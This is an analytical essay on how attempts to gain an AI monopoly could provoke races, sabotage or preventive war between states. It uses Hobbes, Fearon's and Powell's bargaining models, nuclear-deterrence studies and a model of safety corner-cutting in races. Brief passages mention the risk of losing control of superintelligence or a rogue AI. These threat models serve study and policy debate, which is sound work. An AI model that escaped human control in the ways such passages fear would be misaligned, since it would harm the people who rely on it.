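# How bids to establish an AI monopoly can intensify races and conflict

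## What is a bid for an AI monopoly, and why is getting there a problem?

An AI monopoly exists when one state, alliance or company has exclusive control of the most powerful AI for long enough that no rival can match it. Nobody has one now. The United States and China are the two largest players, and companies in both countries build advanced models and chips. A bid for monopoly is a deliberate attempt to gain that control, or conduct that rivals mistake for one. The definition includes misread conduct because governments react to what they believe a rival is doing, even when they are wrong.

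Some writers hold that dangerous AI will be safe only when one power controls it. Even if they are right, someone has to move from the present rivalry to that monopoly while rivals can see at least part of the attempt and can still act against it. The transition problem is the danger that arises between the start of a bid for monopoly and its success or failure.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that superintelligence might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. It is uncertain when such AI might arrive. In a 2023 survey cited in the paper, 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI could outperform people on nearly all tasks by 2047.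 Estimates have shortened quickly since then. Many now expect AGI within a decade, and a few maintain that it is already here.

An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing progress in which AI systems do part of the work of AI research, and the better systems that result do more of it. A similar loop might develop in chip design and manufacturing. On this view, a lead of a few months could become permanent. Rendall and colleagues think AI coding agents may already show the early stages of the research loop. They also report sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything.

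People who worry about such a gap usually have in mind a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. This is different from a monopoly. According to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949. It had great influence but could not simply dictate to the Soviet Union, and its monopoly lasted only four years. Those who want an AI monopoly for the sake of safety need both exclusive control and the power to keep others from ending it.

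### The Leviathan argument

The case for an AI monopoly borrows from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people who live without a common power to keep them in awe live in a condition of war. Applied to AI, the reasoning goes roughly as follows.

1. Rivalry over dangerous AI is unsafe, because competitors cut corners on safety and any one of them might cause a catastrophe.
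2. No competitor can trust the others to stop, so none of them stops.
3. One overwhelming power would end the rivalry, since nobody else could hope to win it.
4. Somebody should therefore create such a power.

An AI Leviathan is a proposed monopoly on certain decisive AI capabilities, intended to ensure that no person or rogue AI could destroy the world. The Slow Panic, a newsletter, compares it to Hobbes's sovereign, who held a monopoly on violence to keep the peace. In one version, the first group to reach AGI would use its advantage to stop anyone else from deploying the technology dangerously. The newsletter compares this to Bertrand Russell's argument after the Second World War that the United States should enforce its nuclear monopoly on the whole world to prevent an arms race.

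*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) also uses the phrase "AI Leviathan", but for many AI agents that delegate their power to a common institution, which then restrains any agent that turns malicious. This arrangement fails once one agent is stronger than the rest combined. Whoever seeks an AI monopoly is trying to reach that condition, so the two ideas are nearly opposites.

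Hobbes supports the claim that nobody will stop alone well. He writes that reason tells each man to lay down his right to everything, but only when others do the same, because a man who does it by himself would "expose himself to prey". He gives less support for extending the argument from persons to states. He saw that kings live in the "posture of gladiators", with weapons pointed at one another and spies in one another's countries. But he added that this does not bring the misery that lawlessness brings to individuals, because kings still protect the industry of their subjects. The case for a Leviathan over states therefore needs a further premise, that rivalry over AI threatens ordinary life as badly as the absence of any government would. Some people find that premise plausible because humans might lose control of superintelligence, or an enemy might use it to disarm everyone else.

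Even if one overwhelming power would end the rivalry, it does not follow that somebody should try to create it. The argument is based on a comparison between a world of permanent rivalry and a safer world in which the single power is already in place. It leaves out the years in between, which could include a faster race or a war. A bid might also fail after causing both. The case for creating such a power therefore needs some estimate of the harm done along the way.

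### Why frightened rivals act early

Hobbes also helps explain what goes wrong on the way to a monopoly. In chapter 13 of Leviathan, he argues that men are roughly equal because even the weakest can kill the strongest, "by secret machination or by confederacy" with others in the same danger. If two men want something they cannot both have, they become enemies, and each has reason to distrust the other. Hobbes calls this distrust "diffidence" and concludes that the most reasonable way for a man to make himself secure is "anticipation", which a modern-English version renders as "strike first". This means mastering everyone he can, by force or trickery, "till he see no other power great enough to endanger him".

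Anticipation does not require anyone to be greedy or cruel. Hobbes grants that some people enjoy conquest for its own sake, but he argues that even those who would gladly stay "at ease within modest bounds" must increase their power, because they could not survive for long by only defending themselves. He lists competition, diffidence (distrust) and glory as the causes of quarrel, and says that diffidence makes men invade for safety. A state that only wants to avoid subjugation may therefore behave, for a while, much like one that wants to subjugate others.

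A government that fears a rival's AI tries to become so strong that no other power can endanger it, which is close to the definition of a bid for AI monopoly. Its rival sees this and has the same reason to act. Both are prudent by Hobbes's standard, but they make each other less safe.

Timing makes matters worse, because while the bid is under way, rivals have a strong reason to stop it and still have the means, which for China and the United States include nuclear weapons. Only a completed monopoly with a decisive advantage would end the equality Hobbes describes, in which the weak can still hurt the strong. A promise to use the coming power gently may not calm rivals, because the winner could break it later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

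In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race for superintelligence also make the race extremely dangerous. A government would race because it believed that superintelligence confers a decisive military advantage. A shorter version of the argument in AI Frontiers says that, if this belief is true, China would rationally regard an American project as a threat to its existence, and its planners would have to choose between permanent subordination and military action. The greater the expected advantage, the more reason a rival has to prevent it. Katzke and Futerman count conflict between great powers as the first of three barriers to "winning". The other two are the difficulty of keeping control of the system and of preventing its controllers from gaining unchecked power at home.

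The argument is most open to doubt where it assumes that a rival's leaders believe superintelligence is possible. If they think it is fantasy, they have no reason to fear another state getting it first. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they lack concrete evidence of it, and they find it hard to imagine a nuclear-armed state going to war over activity that looks harmless. They think that could change if it became clear that the other side's leading systems were undergoing an intelligence explosion. How much a rival fears a bid will therefore depend a good deal on what it can see of the bid.

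### Three forms a bid can take

The most visible kind of bid, and the easiest to make, is a declared national goal, in which a leader or an official document announces that the country means to win. The announcement doesn't build any AI, but rivals can learn something about the country's intentions from it. Hobbes would have thought this important, because he held that war consists in a known disposition to fight, just as foul weather consists in a tendency to rain over many days rather than in a single shower.

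An exclusive project goes further because it creates capability. A government gathers researchers, chips and money into one programme and excludes outsiders. The usual model is the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb. AI Frontiers puts its cost at about $30 billion in today's money. Even if the officials running an exclusive AI project insist that their aims are defensive, rivals will still have to plan for what it could produce.

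In the remaining form, a company takes the lead for ordinary commercial reasons, but foreign governments may see that lead as its home state's. American policy gives them reason to do so. The day after he took office in January 2025, President Donald Trump announced his support for Stargate, a privately funded venture whose investors promised between $100 billion and $500 billion for data centres and other AI infrastructure. *Trump* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState, reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration blocked foreign access to the most advanced models of the AI company Anthropic on national-security grounds. The Pentagon had already barred Anthropic from government use, so the company was hardly working closely with the state. A foreign official could still reasonably conclude that Washington decides who may use the best American AI.

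### Who has called for what

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay urging the United States to compete fiercely. Rendall and colleagues quote his reason: "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", since the leader can give up part of its lead to make the technology safe. He explicitly asks only for a lead, but he wants Washington to use it to negotiate from strength and oversee an international safety regime on the terms it prefers. Of the public statements, his plan therefore comes closest to an AI Leviathan. Rendall and colleagues object that he skips the transition, because he seems to assume that China would not launch a preventive war while the United States was gaining this position, and that the United States could afterwards intimidate or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses.

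Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. It was a proposal and not a policy, because the commission, which Congress created in 2000, only advises Congress. Hyperdimensional's *Questions unasked and unanswered*, a newsletter commentary, said the recommendation made every AI policy researcher's phone light up at once. The comparison to the Manhattan Project suggests a bid for monopoly, since that project was exclusive and did produce a monopoly for a time, although the recommendation's wording calls only for acquiring AGI quickly and not for denying it to anyone else.

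Rendall and colleagues cite the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, as an example of resistance to regulation for fear of losing ground. They also note that the administration has said it intends to pursue "global AI dominance". Dominance is more than a lead but less than a monopoly, since a dominant firm can have competitors. That distinction may not reassure a government that expects to be dominated.

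Trump has mostly spoken of staying ahead. In July 2026 he told CNBC, "Whoever's number one is going to really win the race" (IANS, *Trump says US must win AI race*, 2026). In Ireland that September, he said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted "to keep it that way" (ChinaTechNews.com, *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead*, 2026). The next day he wrote on social media, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (CBS News, *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*). At the end of the month he told a White House audience that the race would have only a winner and a loser, and he doubted that there was a second place (MK.ru, *Назван исход гонки в ИИ по версии Трампа*, 2026).

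His stated aim is a lead, but he describes second place as defeat. If second place is defeat, a lead is worth as much as a monopoly, and the country in second place has heard this from its rival's president. Others have described a similar goal in milder language, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, who wanted democracies' lead kept "as large as possible" and drew a complaint from Beijing about "narratives of threat".

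The United States has acted less consistently than its slogans suggest. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, which is odd for a country in an all-out race. They also doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, judging by its public statements and actions, but warn that it may feel compelled to race if people come to believe a race is under way. Washington is more suspicious of China's aims. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on "China's Bid to Control the AI Stack", where the stack is the whole chain from chips to trained models.

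A government that concludes its rival is bidding for an AI monopoly may do nothing or give up, as advocates of a commanding lead hope. If it decides to resist, it has four main options. It can race to build its own AI faster, perhaps with less care. It can steal the leader's models or methods to eliminate the lead. It can sabotage the project, for instance with a cyberattack that the victim may struggle to trace. Or it can attack openly. AI Frontiers describes a possible limited strike on data centres, chip plants or laboratories, which Chinese leaders might hope would not trigger full-scale nuclear retaliation.

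## Why might a rival act before the monopoly exists?

Attacking a leading AI project would seriously harm the attacker as well as the leader. Both governments know this, so they have good reason to look for a deal that spares them the damage. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that any explanation of a war between sensible governments has to show why they did not find a deal that would have avoided it.

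### Why there is usually a deal to be had

Suppose two states dispute something worth 10. The rival would have a 0.4 probability of winning it in a war, and each side would lose 1 by fighting. The rival can therefore expect 4 minus 1, or 3, from a war, and the other state can expect 6 minus 1, or 5. Because war would destroy 2 of the 10, any peaceful division that gives the rival between 3 and 5 leaves both states better off than fighting.

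Fearon uses this reasoning against several familiar explanations of war. No world government stops states from attacking one another, but that doesn't explain why they would choose something that hurts both of them. A leader's belief that he will gain more than he loses doesn't explain war either, because he could have had the same result with smaller losses by agreement.

One of the two explanations Fearon finds convincing is private information. Governments know things about their own strength and resolve that others do not, and they have a motive to mislead. A weak state may bluff to get better terms, while a strong one may hide its strength because revealing it would spoil its plans. AI projects seem prone to this problem, since a government that proves how capable its system is may also help rivals copy it or prepare against it.

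The other explanation is the commitment problem, in which one side would have reason to break the deal later. It can cause a war even between states that have all the relevant information, and it best fits a bid for monopoly.

Fearon also considered whether states fight because the thing in dispute cannot be divided, but he found this explanation less convincing. An AI monopoly may look indivisible, because two states cannot both have exclusive control. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that even in such disputes, both sides would prefer a lottery with the same odds as the war, since it would avoid the destruction. They don't settle the dispute this way because the loser would have no reason to honour the result. Similarly, an AI leader could offer its rival money, access to the technology or a say in how it is used, but the rival would have to trust the leader to keep its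 word for years.

### Why a rising state's promises are weak

A state on its way to an AI monopoly might sincerely promise to share the profits, but once it had won, neither its rival nor any court could enforce that promise. In Fearon's account, this problem can arise even when each state understands the other's motives perfectly and knows that the other would like to avoid a war, because the stronger state will later be able to get more than it promised to accept.

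Fearon also argues that a weakening state may attack even if it does not expect an invasion, because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger. His example is the war over Kuwait. Iraq would not have invaded the United States even if it had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, but it would have gained a great deal of leverage over the United States, which relied on oil. A rival of the leading AI state might similarly feel safe from invasion but expect to spend decades accepting terms of trade and territorial settlements that the leader dictated.

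Powell worked out when a shift in power leads to war. A rising state can try to buy off its rival while the rival is still strong. It can offer at most everything there is to divide now, plus a promised share of the future. The rival will not believe a promise that would leave the rising state with less than it could later take by force. If the present offer and the most the rising state can credibly promise add up to less than the rival could get by fighting today, the rival fights. Powell found the same mechanism in models of coups, civil wars and wars between states, where the danger comes from a large and rapid shift in power.

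### A worked example

In a simplified model, the stake is worth 1 this year and w over all later years together. The rival would win a war with probability p if it fought now and p' if it fought after the leader's AI had matured. Whoever wins keeps the stake for good. War reduces the rival's payoff by k.

1. If the rival fights now, it can expect p(1 + w) − k.
2. If it waits, the leader can give it at most the whole of this year's stake, which is 1.
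3. In later years it can expect only what its reduced strength could win, which is p'w.
4. It therefore fights when p(1 + w) − k is greater than 1 + p'w. This rearranges to w(p − p') > 1 − p + k.

The left side is the rival's loss from letting its strength fall. The right side contains the cost of war and 1 − p, the amount by which the leader's best offer for this year exceeds the share the rival could expect to win this year by fighting.

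If w is 9, p is 0.4 and p' is 0.05, then out of a total of 10, fighting is worth 4 − k to the rival and waiting is worth 1.45. The rival therefore does better by fighting only if k is below 2.55. It would gain from a short war in which k is 1, but it would do better to wait than to fight a nuclear war in which k is 8, even though it expects to lose almost all its influence by waiting.

The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Suppose the same decline took seven years, with the rival's chance of winning falling by 0.05 each year and the later years always worth 9. The rival would then lose 0.45 by waiting a year, and the leader could more than make up for that out of the current year's stake. The rival would have no reason to fight, even if war destroyed nothing. After seven years it would be just as weak as in the sudden case, but without either side having had a reason to go to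 war. A leader whose advantage grows slowly can therefore keep the peace by compensating the rival a little each year. An intelligence explosion would make this much harder, because the shift could be over before the leader had compensated the rival more than once.

The rival may also doubt that the shift will happen. Let q be the probability it gives to the shift. Without the shift, the rival keeps its 0.4 chance and can expect 3.6 from the later years, compared with 0.45 if the shift happens. Waiting is then worth 4.6 − 3.15q. A war that costs 1 is worth 3, so the rival fights only if q is above about 0.51. On these numbers, a government that thinks superintelligence is a remote possibility would not fight.

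The example leaves out the costs of a later war, which can make the rival more or less likely to fight now. Once the leader is strong, it may offer less than p'w, because the rival will also give something up to avoid fighting. In Fearon's model, the rising state offers the least the rival will accept. If a later war would cost the rival 0.45 or more, the rival could then expect nothing from the later years, and it would fight now at any cost below 3. Powell's limit on what the rising state can credibly promise makes peace more likely, because the leader would also give something up to avoid a later war. If a later war would cost the leader 1, it could promise the rival up to 1.45 from the later years, and the rival would fight now only if war cost it less than 1.55.

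Another simplification is that a war settles the matter for good. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the standard theory does not specify how fighting solves the commitment problem. The objection seems serious for AI. A rival that destroyed the leader's data centres would leave behind the researchers and most of what they know, so it might face the same problem again a few years later.

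In Powell's model, war destroys a fraction d of everything in dispute. When both states care a lot about the future, a fall of D in the rival's chance of winning leads to war if D(1 − d) is greater than d. If war destroys a fifth of the stake, D has to be more than 0.25. If war destroys half, D would have to be more than 1, which is impossible for a fall in probability. This is a strong reason to doubt that a sensible government would deliberately choose a full nuclear war to stop a rival's AI.

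A government that rules out nuclear war might still try sabotage or a limited military strike. In the worked example, preventing the shift altogether is worth 3.15 to the rival. An act of sabotage with a one-in-five chance of preventing it would be worth trying if the rival expected to lose less than 0.63 by doing so, and that loss might be small if the leader could not tell who was responsible. A limited strike is harder to judge because the expected loss depends mostly on the risk of escalation. Suppose nuclear war means a loss of 8, the strike otherwise involves little loss, and it has the same chance of success as the war in the example. The rival could then accept up to about a 32% risk of nuclear war and still prefer striking to waiting. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a government might accept a risk of nuclear war even if it would never choose to start one.

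### When fear alone is enough

The explanations so far don't depend on rivals misunderstanding each other. Other theories explain how two states that mean no harm can come to threaten each other, which is close to what Hobbes meant by anticipation.

In *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis analysed the security dilemma, in which what one state does for its own safety makes others less safe. He argued that the dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage over attack, and when others can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one. The second condition is hard to meet with AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military uses of AI are deeply integrated and often functionally identical, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University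 of Pennsylvania. A foreign analyst looking at satellite pictures of a new data centre can't tell whether its owner will use it to design medicines or cyberattacks.

Fearon guesses that AI would favour the defender in ground warfare, because it would improve targeting on both sides and attackers have to expose themselves by crossing open ground.

In his 1995 article, Fearon doubted that the security dilemma could explain a war by itself. A state might arm itself out of fear and frighten its neighbour into attacking. If the state foresaw the attack, we still need to know why it did not bargain. If it miscalculated, we need to know why the two governments could not clear up the mistake by talking. Fearon accepted that the dilemma may well encourage arms races, so Jervis's theory may better explain why AI rivals would race than why one of them would attack.

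In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, examined whether a small initial chance of attack could grow through a "multiplier" effect, as each side fears what the other fears. One government thinks an attack is just possible. The other realises this and worries that the first may strike early to be safe. The first realises that the other is worried, which gives it more reason to strike, and so on. Fear can build this way even if neither side wants anything the other has.

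This kind of fear depends on an advantage in going first. Fearon compares the situation to two gunslingers, each of whom would rather live in peace than fight a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. Powell describes a first-strike advantage as another shift in power, because a state that negotiates gives its opponent the chance to strike first.

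It is uncertain how often such fears cause wars. Fearon notes that Powell (1989) found no such spiral between fully rational opponents. He also points out that European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in striking first, yet had been at peace until then with the same weapons. He thinks a first-strike advantage more likely makes other disputes harder to settle, because it leaves fewer deals that both sides would keep.

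A bid for AI monopoly could give a rival both preventive and pre-emptive motives to attack. A preventive attack aims to stop an opponent from becoming stronger later, while a pre-emptive attack answers an assault that seems imminent. The rival would have both motives if the leader's AI appeared close to disarming the rival's nuclear forces. Schelling warned that a side with too great a capacity for surprise attack may lead its enemy to strike first to avoid losing its weapons, in a passage quoted in the forum post *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*.

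### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

In the worked example, the rival's chance of getting its way falls from 0.4 to 0.05. A nuclear power's chance seems unlikely to fall that far on matters of survival unless it loses its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an enemy's first strike.

Aschenbrenner, who wrote *Situational Awareness*, thinks superintelligent systems could use sensors to find an enemy's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny autonomous drones to disable them, according to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025). If he is right, the paper adds, the first nuclear power to develop AGI would soon be the only nuclear power and could demand tribute from everyone else. Goldstein and Salib are unsure that he is right.

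Fearon argues in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues that even an AI leader with an enormous economy and excellent drones would find a nuclear state too dangerous to conquer. Nuclear weapons allow a state to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon says AI could change this only by making possible either a first strike that disarms the enemy completely or a nearly perfect defence, and he expects neither.

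A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same moment. If an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, it would still have about a 10% chance of missing at least one, which might be enough to destroy several cities. Fearon stresses that the attacker could not know its odds, because the operation would depend on thousands of uncertain steps and could not be rehearsed under real conditions. He draws on Edward Geist, who argues that decoys and other deception can make finding the weapons arbitrarily harder, and that no computer may be able to combine the data from all the sensors.

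A cyberattack on the enemy's command system would avoid the need to find every weapon. But Fearon thinks the effect would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. The defender could also isolate its systems more rigorously from outside networks and rely on printed tables of random codes. Goldstein and Salib add that nuclear weapons are simple by modern standards and that missiles can run on technology 1950s engineers would recognise, which leaves a clever attacker less to exploit.

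Perfect defence looks even harder. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and a state that no longer trusted its missiles could deliver its bombs in other ways. Fearon suggests that a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into a country, since smugglers can already bring in huge quantities of drugs. Russia's worries about American missile defence already appear to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo.

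Fearon's argument relies on defenders having time to respond, and a group at OpenAI gives a reason to be less confident in it. In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. A decade later, the field would have made as much progress as it would in about a century at the old rate, and the last of the twelve new American Columbia-class submarines would not yet have gone on its first deployment. Better superconductors, for example, could make it practical to detect the magnetic traces of metal hulls. The scenario is hypothetical, and the group acknowledges that no breakthrough in this area has been confirmed. But Fearon concedes that how quickly defenders respond will depend on many political and organisational circumstances.

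Fearon's argument about a planned disarming strike seems stronger than Aschenbrenner's. Aschenbrenner needs everything to work at once against an opponent who is trying to prevent it, and the attacker would be risking its own cities. But this conclusion applies only to states whose nuclear forces are well protected, and it doesn't rule out a smaller shift in power. Goldstein and Salib point out that nuclear threats are believable only when the stakes are high enough. An AI leader might therefore win repeated proxy wars without attacking its rival's arsenal. They conclude that if the United States lost the race, it could no longer police the globe but could still defend its own territory. The same reasoning suggests that China could lose a good deal of influence in Asia without facing conquest.

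In the worked example, effective deterrence makes an attack less attractive to the rival in two ways. It keeps the rival's later position from collapsing on the matters it cares about most, and it means an open war would still be very destructive.

Deterrence may survive only because the weaker side takes dangerous steps to preserve it. Goldstein and Salib mention "dead hand" systems that launch automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the order, and note that a state that feared drone assassinations could authorise more people to launch. Fearon's smuggled bombs are another example. A rival could take all these steps without attacking anyone, but they would still raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorised nuclear war during the bid for monopoly.

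### What the rival believes

The numbers p' and q in the example are the rival's own estimates. The RAND researcher Karl Mueller, in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders' beliefs about how soon AGI will arrive matter more for deterrence than its actual pace. Even if a disarming strike is technically impossible, a government that thinks its rival is about to gain the ability to launch one may attack to prevent it. Pruet and colleagues argue that a nation is less likely to act pre-emptively if it believes it has time to respond to a rival's AI. They expect the side that is behind to have little motive to attack if AI improves gradually, but a much stronger one if a leap in capability would quickly be decisive.

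Better information would not necessarily remove the danger. In her contribution to the collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest risk lies in a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, when states may misjudge one another, and that a faster and more transparent race might therefore be more stable. That is reasonable if ignorance is the main cause of war, but if the main cause is the commitment problem, a faster race is worse because power shifts more abruptly and the leader has less time to compensate its rival.

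Powell's account of the 1930s shows how knowledge can make war more likely. In 1938, after Germany annexed Austria, a senior British official still thought that Hitler's aims might be limited. After Germany occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, Britain became more certain of what Hitler wanted and concluded that it would rather fight him than satisfy him. A government that learned for certain that its rival was months away from a decisive strategic advantage might reason the same way.

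Mistaken beliefs can also make a rival less likely to attack. Mueller suggests that China's leaders may have no interest in attacking American AI projects. They might be content to let the Americans develop AGI first, expecting China to copy the technology and put it to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. Leaders with these beliefs would give q a low value and would probably prefer spying to bombing.

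Suppose Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence and the true chance of a decisive shift is only 5%. A rival that believed him would not fight a war that reduced its payoff by 1, but one that put the chance at 60% would, because it would value waiting at 2.71 and fighting at 3.

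## Does a commanding AI lead make rivals give up or push harder?

A government that decides not to attack a rival's AI project must still decide whether to keep competing with it. Supporters of a large American lead expect China to slow down or accept American terms once it sees that it cannot win. Critics expect China to spend more and take greater risks. Political scientists had much the same argument about the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

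### The deterrence model and the spiral model

Robert Jervis set out both sides in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In the deterrence model, the danger is an ambitious state that takes concessions as a sign of weakness and keeps pushing until it meets an opponent with the strength and resolve to stop it. The usual example is the Munich agreement of 1938, when Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia and he soon took more.

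In the spiral model, the danger comes from fear. The model adds a misreading to the security dilemma. A state that arms for safety assumes that everyone knows its intentions are defensive, so when a frightened neighbour arms in response, the state takes the neighbour's buildup as proof of hostility. The usual example is Europe before the First World War.

If one side pulls ahead in AI, the deterrence model predicts that its rival will lower its ambitions because they have become harder to achieve. The spiral model predicts that the rival will race harder because it has more to fear. Jervis thought proponents of the two models disagreed mainly about what the adversary wanted. Firmness works on a state that would expand if it could, but it provokes a state that is already afraid. This makes it hard to choose a policy, since China would denounce an American lead and fund its own AI projects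 whether it was ambitious or frightened.

Whether a rival gives up or pushes harder depends on its intentions and on whether it thinks it can catch up. Even a frightened state might stop racing if it saw no chance of winning. The leader might then behave better too, since nobody would be close behind, which is Aschenbrenner's case for a healthy lead. The argument that a lead calms the race therefore requires the laggard to give up and the leader to use its spare time well. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the leader would do so, because the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people want.

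### What nuclear superiority achieved

No country has yet held a commanding lead in advanced AI, so the closest statistical evidence comes from nuclear weapons. As the Carnegie Endowment (2023) describes it, the argument for nuclear superiority is that the weaker state in a crisis is more likely to give way, because it would fare worse in a nuclear war. Carnegie also quotes the scholars Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who say that both Cold War superpowers understood the benefits of being ahead and that "neither was willing to risk falling behind". This supports the view that superiority is worth having, but it gives little reason to expect a rival to accept inferiority, since neither superpower did.

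*Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig, 2013) studied 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in crises and found that states with more nuclear weapons than their opponents tended to get better outcomes. Kroenig argues that a superior state would lose less in a nuclear war, so it will run a higher risk of one and can hold out for longer. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter in his later book, reports that the superior state was over ten times more likely to achieve its basic goals.

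By contrast, *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) found that compellent threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than those from other states. It examined more than 200 such threats made between 1918 and 2001, in which one state used military force to back a demand that another change its behaviour. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are little use for seizing what a state wants, and that using them as punishment would do the user too much harm for the threat to be believable. According to the Arms Control Association's book review, *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, just 10 of the 210 threats in the data were successful threats by nuclear states. *Standoffs*, a chapter in Sechser and Fuhrmann's later book, reports that even nuclear superiority over the target did not help.

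These studies measure different things. Kroenig looks only at crises between nuclear powers and counts a state as winning if it achieved its goals, which could mean keeping what it already had. Sechser and Fuhrmann look for targets that gave in to a demand before the challenger used force, and many of their targets had no nuclear weapons. Nuclear superiority may help a state resist pressure without helping it coerce others. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) adds that different crises follow different logics, which helps explain why results change with the choice of cases and methods.

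Kroenig's tenfold figure also rests on few events. South Asian Voices, a policy website, notes that his 52 pairings come from only 20 crises between 1945 and 2001, so many describe the same confrontation. *Survivability Not Superiority*, a reanalysis of his data by Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, found that the ability of a state's weapons to survive an attack mattered more than having the larger arsenal. It warns against drawing strong conclusions even from that, because the sample is small and the results depend on the statistical model. If the finding is right, an AI leader should care less about being ahead than about whether its rival can still retaliate.

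Another difficulty is that states choose which crises to enter. *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* finds that superiority is associated with victory when the two arsenals are similar in size, but gives no advantage when they are very unequal. A much weaker state usually gives in before a crisis begins, unless backing down would also threaten its existence, so the lopsided crises that do occur are those in which the weaker side has the most to lose. Downes and Glaser make a related point about both camps in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*. If states can stay out of a crisis, the ones that enter will be well matched, and nobody could predict the winner beforehand.

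The nuclear studies give some reason to expect a large AI lead to win concessions from weaker rivals on limited matters, such as trade rules or technical standards. Rivals may make these concessions quietly, so no list of crises would record them. But the studies give little reason to expect a rival to stop competing when it thinks everything is at stake, and a government may believe that its survival depends on preventing an AI monopoly.

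### Who cuts corners in a race?

Game theorists have studied a narrower question. If competitors can develop AI faster by neglecting safety, which of them will do it?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is assigned a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

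A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the team's enmity towards the winner. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ.

1. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ.
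2. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up.
3. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e).
4. The runner-up therefore holds back as long as s is no more than Δ/e.

The leader can maintain a safety level of Δ/e, its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 0.5, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.6 and leaves a 40% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.5 allows complete safety. This is Aschenbrenner's argument in mathematical form, and here the runner-up does give up.

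The result assumes that enmity stays fixed as the lead grows. Suppose a country increases its lead from 0.3 to 0.5, but its talk of dominance raises enmity from 0.5 to 1. Its safety level falls from 0.6 to 0.5 despite its larger lead. A bid for monopoly could easily have this effect, because it aims at a larger lead and gives rivals a reason to fear the leader's success.

Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's triumph. Some governments might feel that way. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

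The number of teams and what they know about one another also matter. With µ set at 2, the paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% |

Knowledge of capabilities increases the danger in this example because a leader that discovers a rival just behind it drops its precautions, while a team that knows nothing has to choose a level of precaution that makes sense on average. But when enmity is low and a team gains a lot by skimping on safety, it can be safer for every team to know everyone's capability than for each to know only its own.

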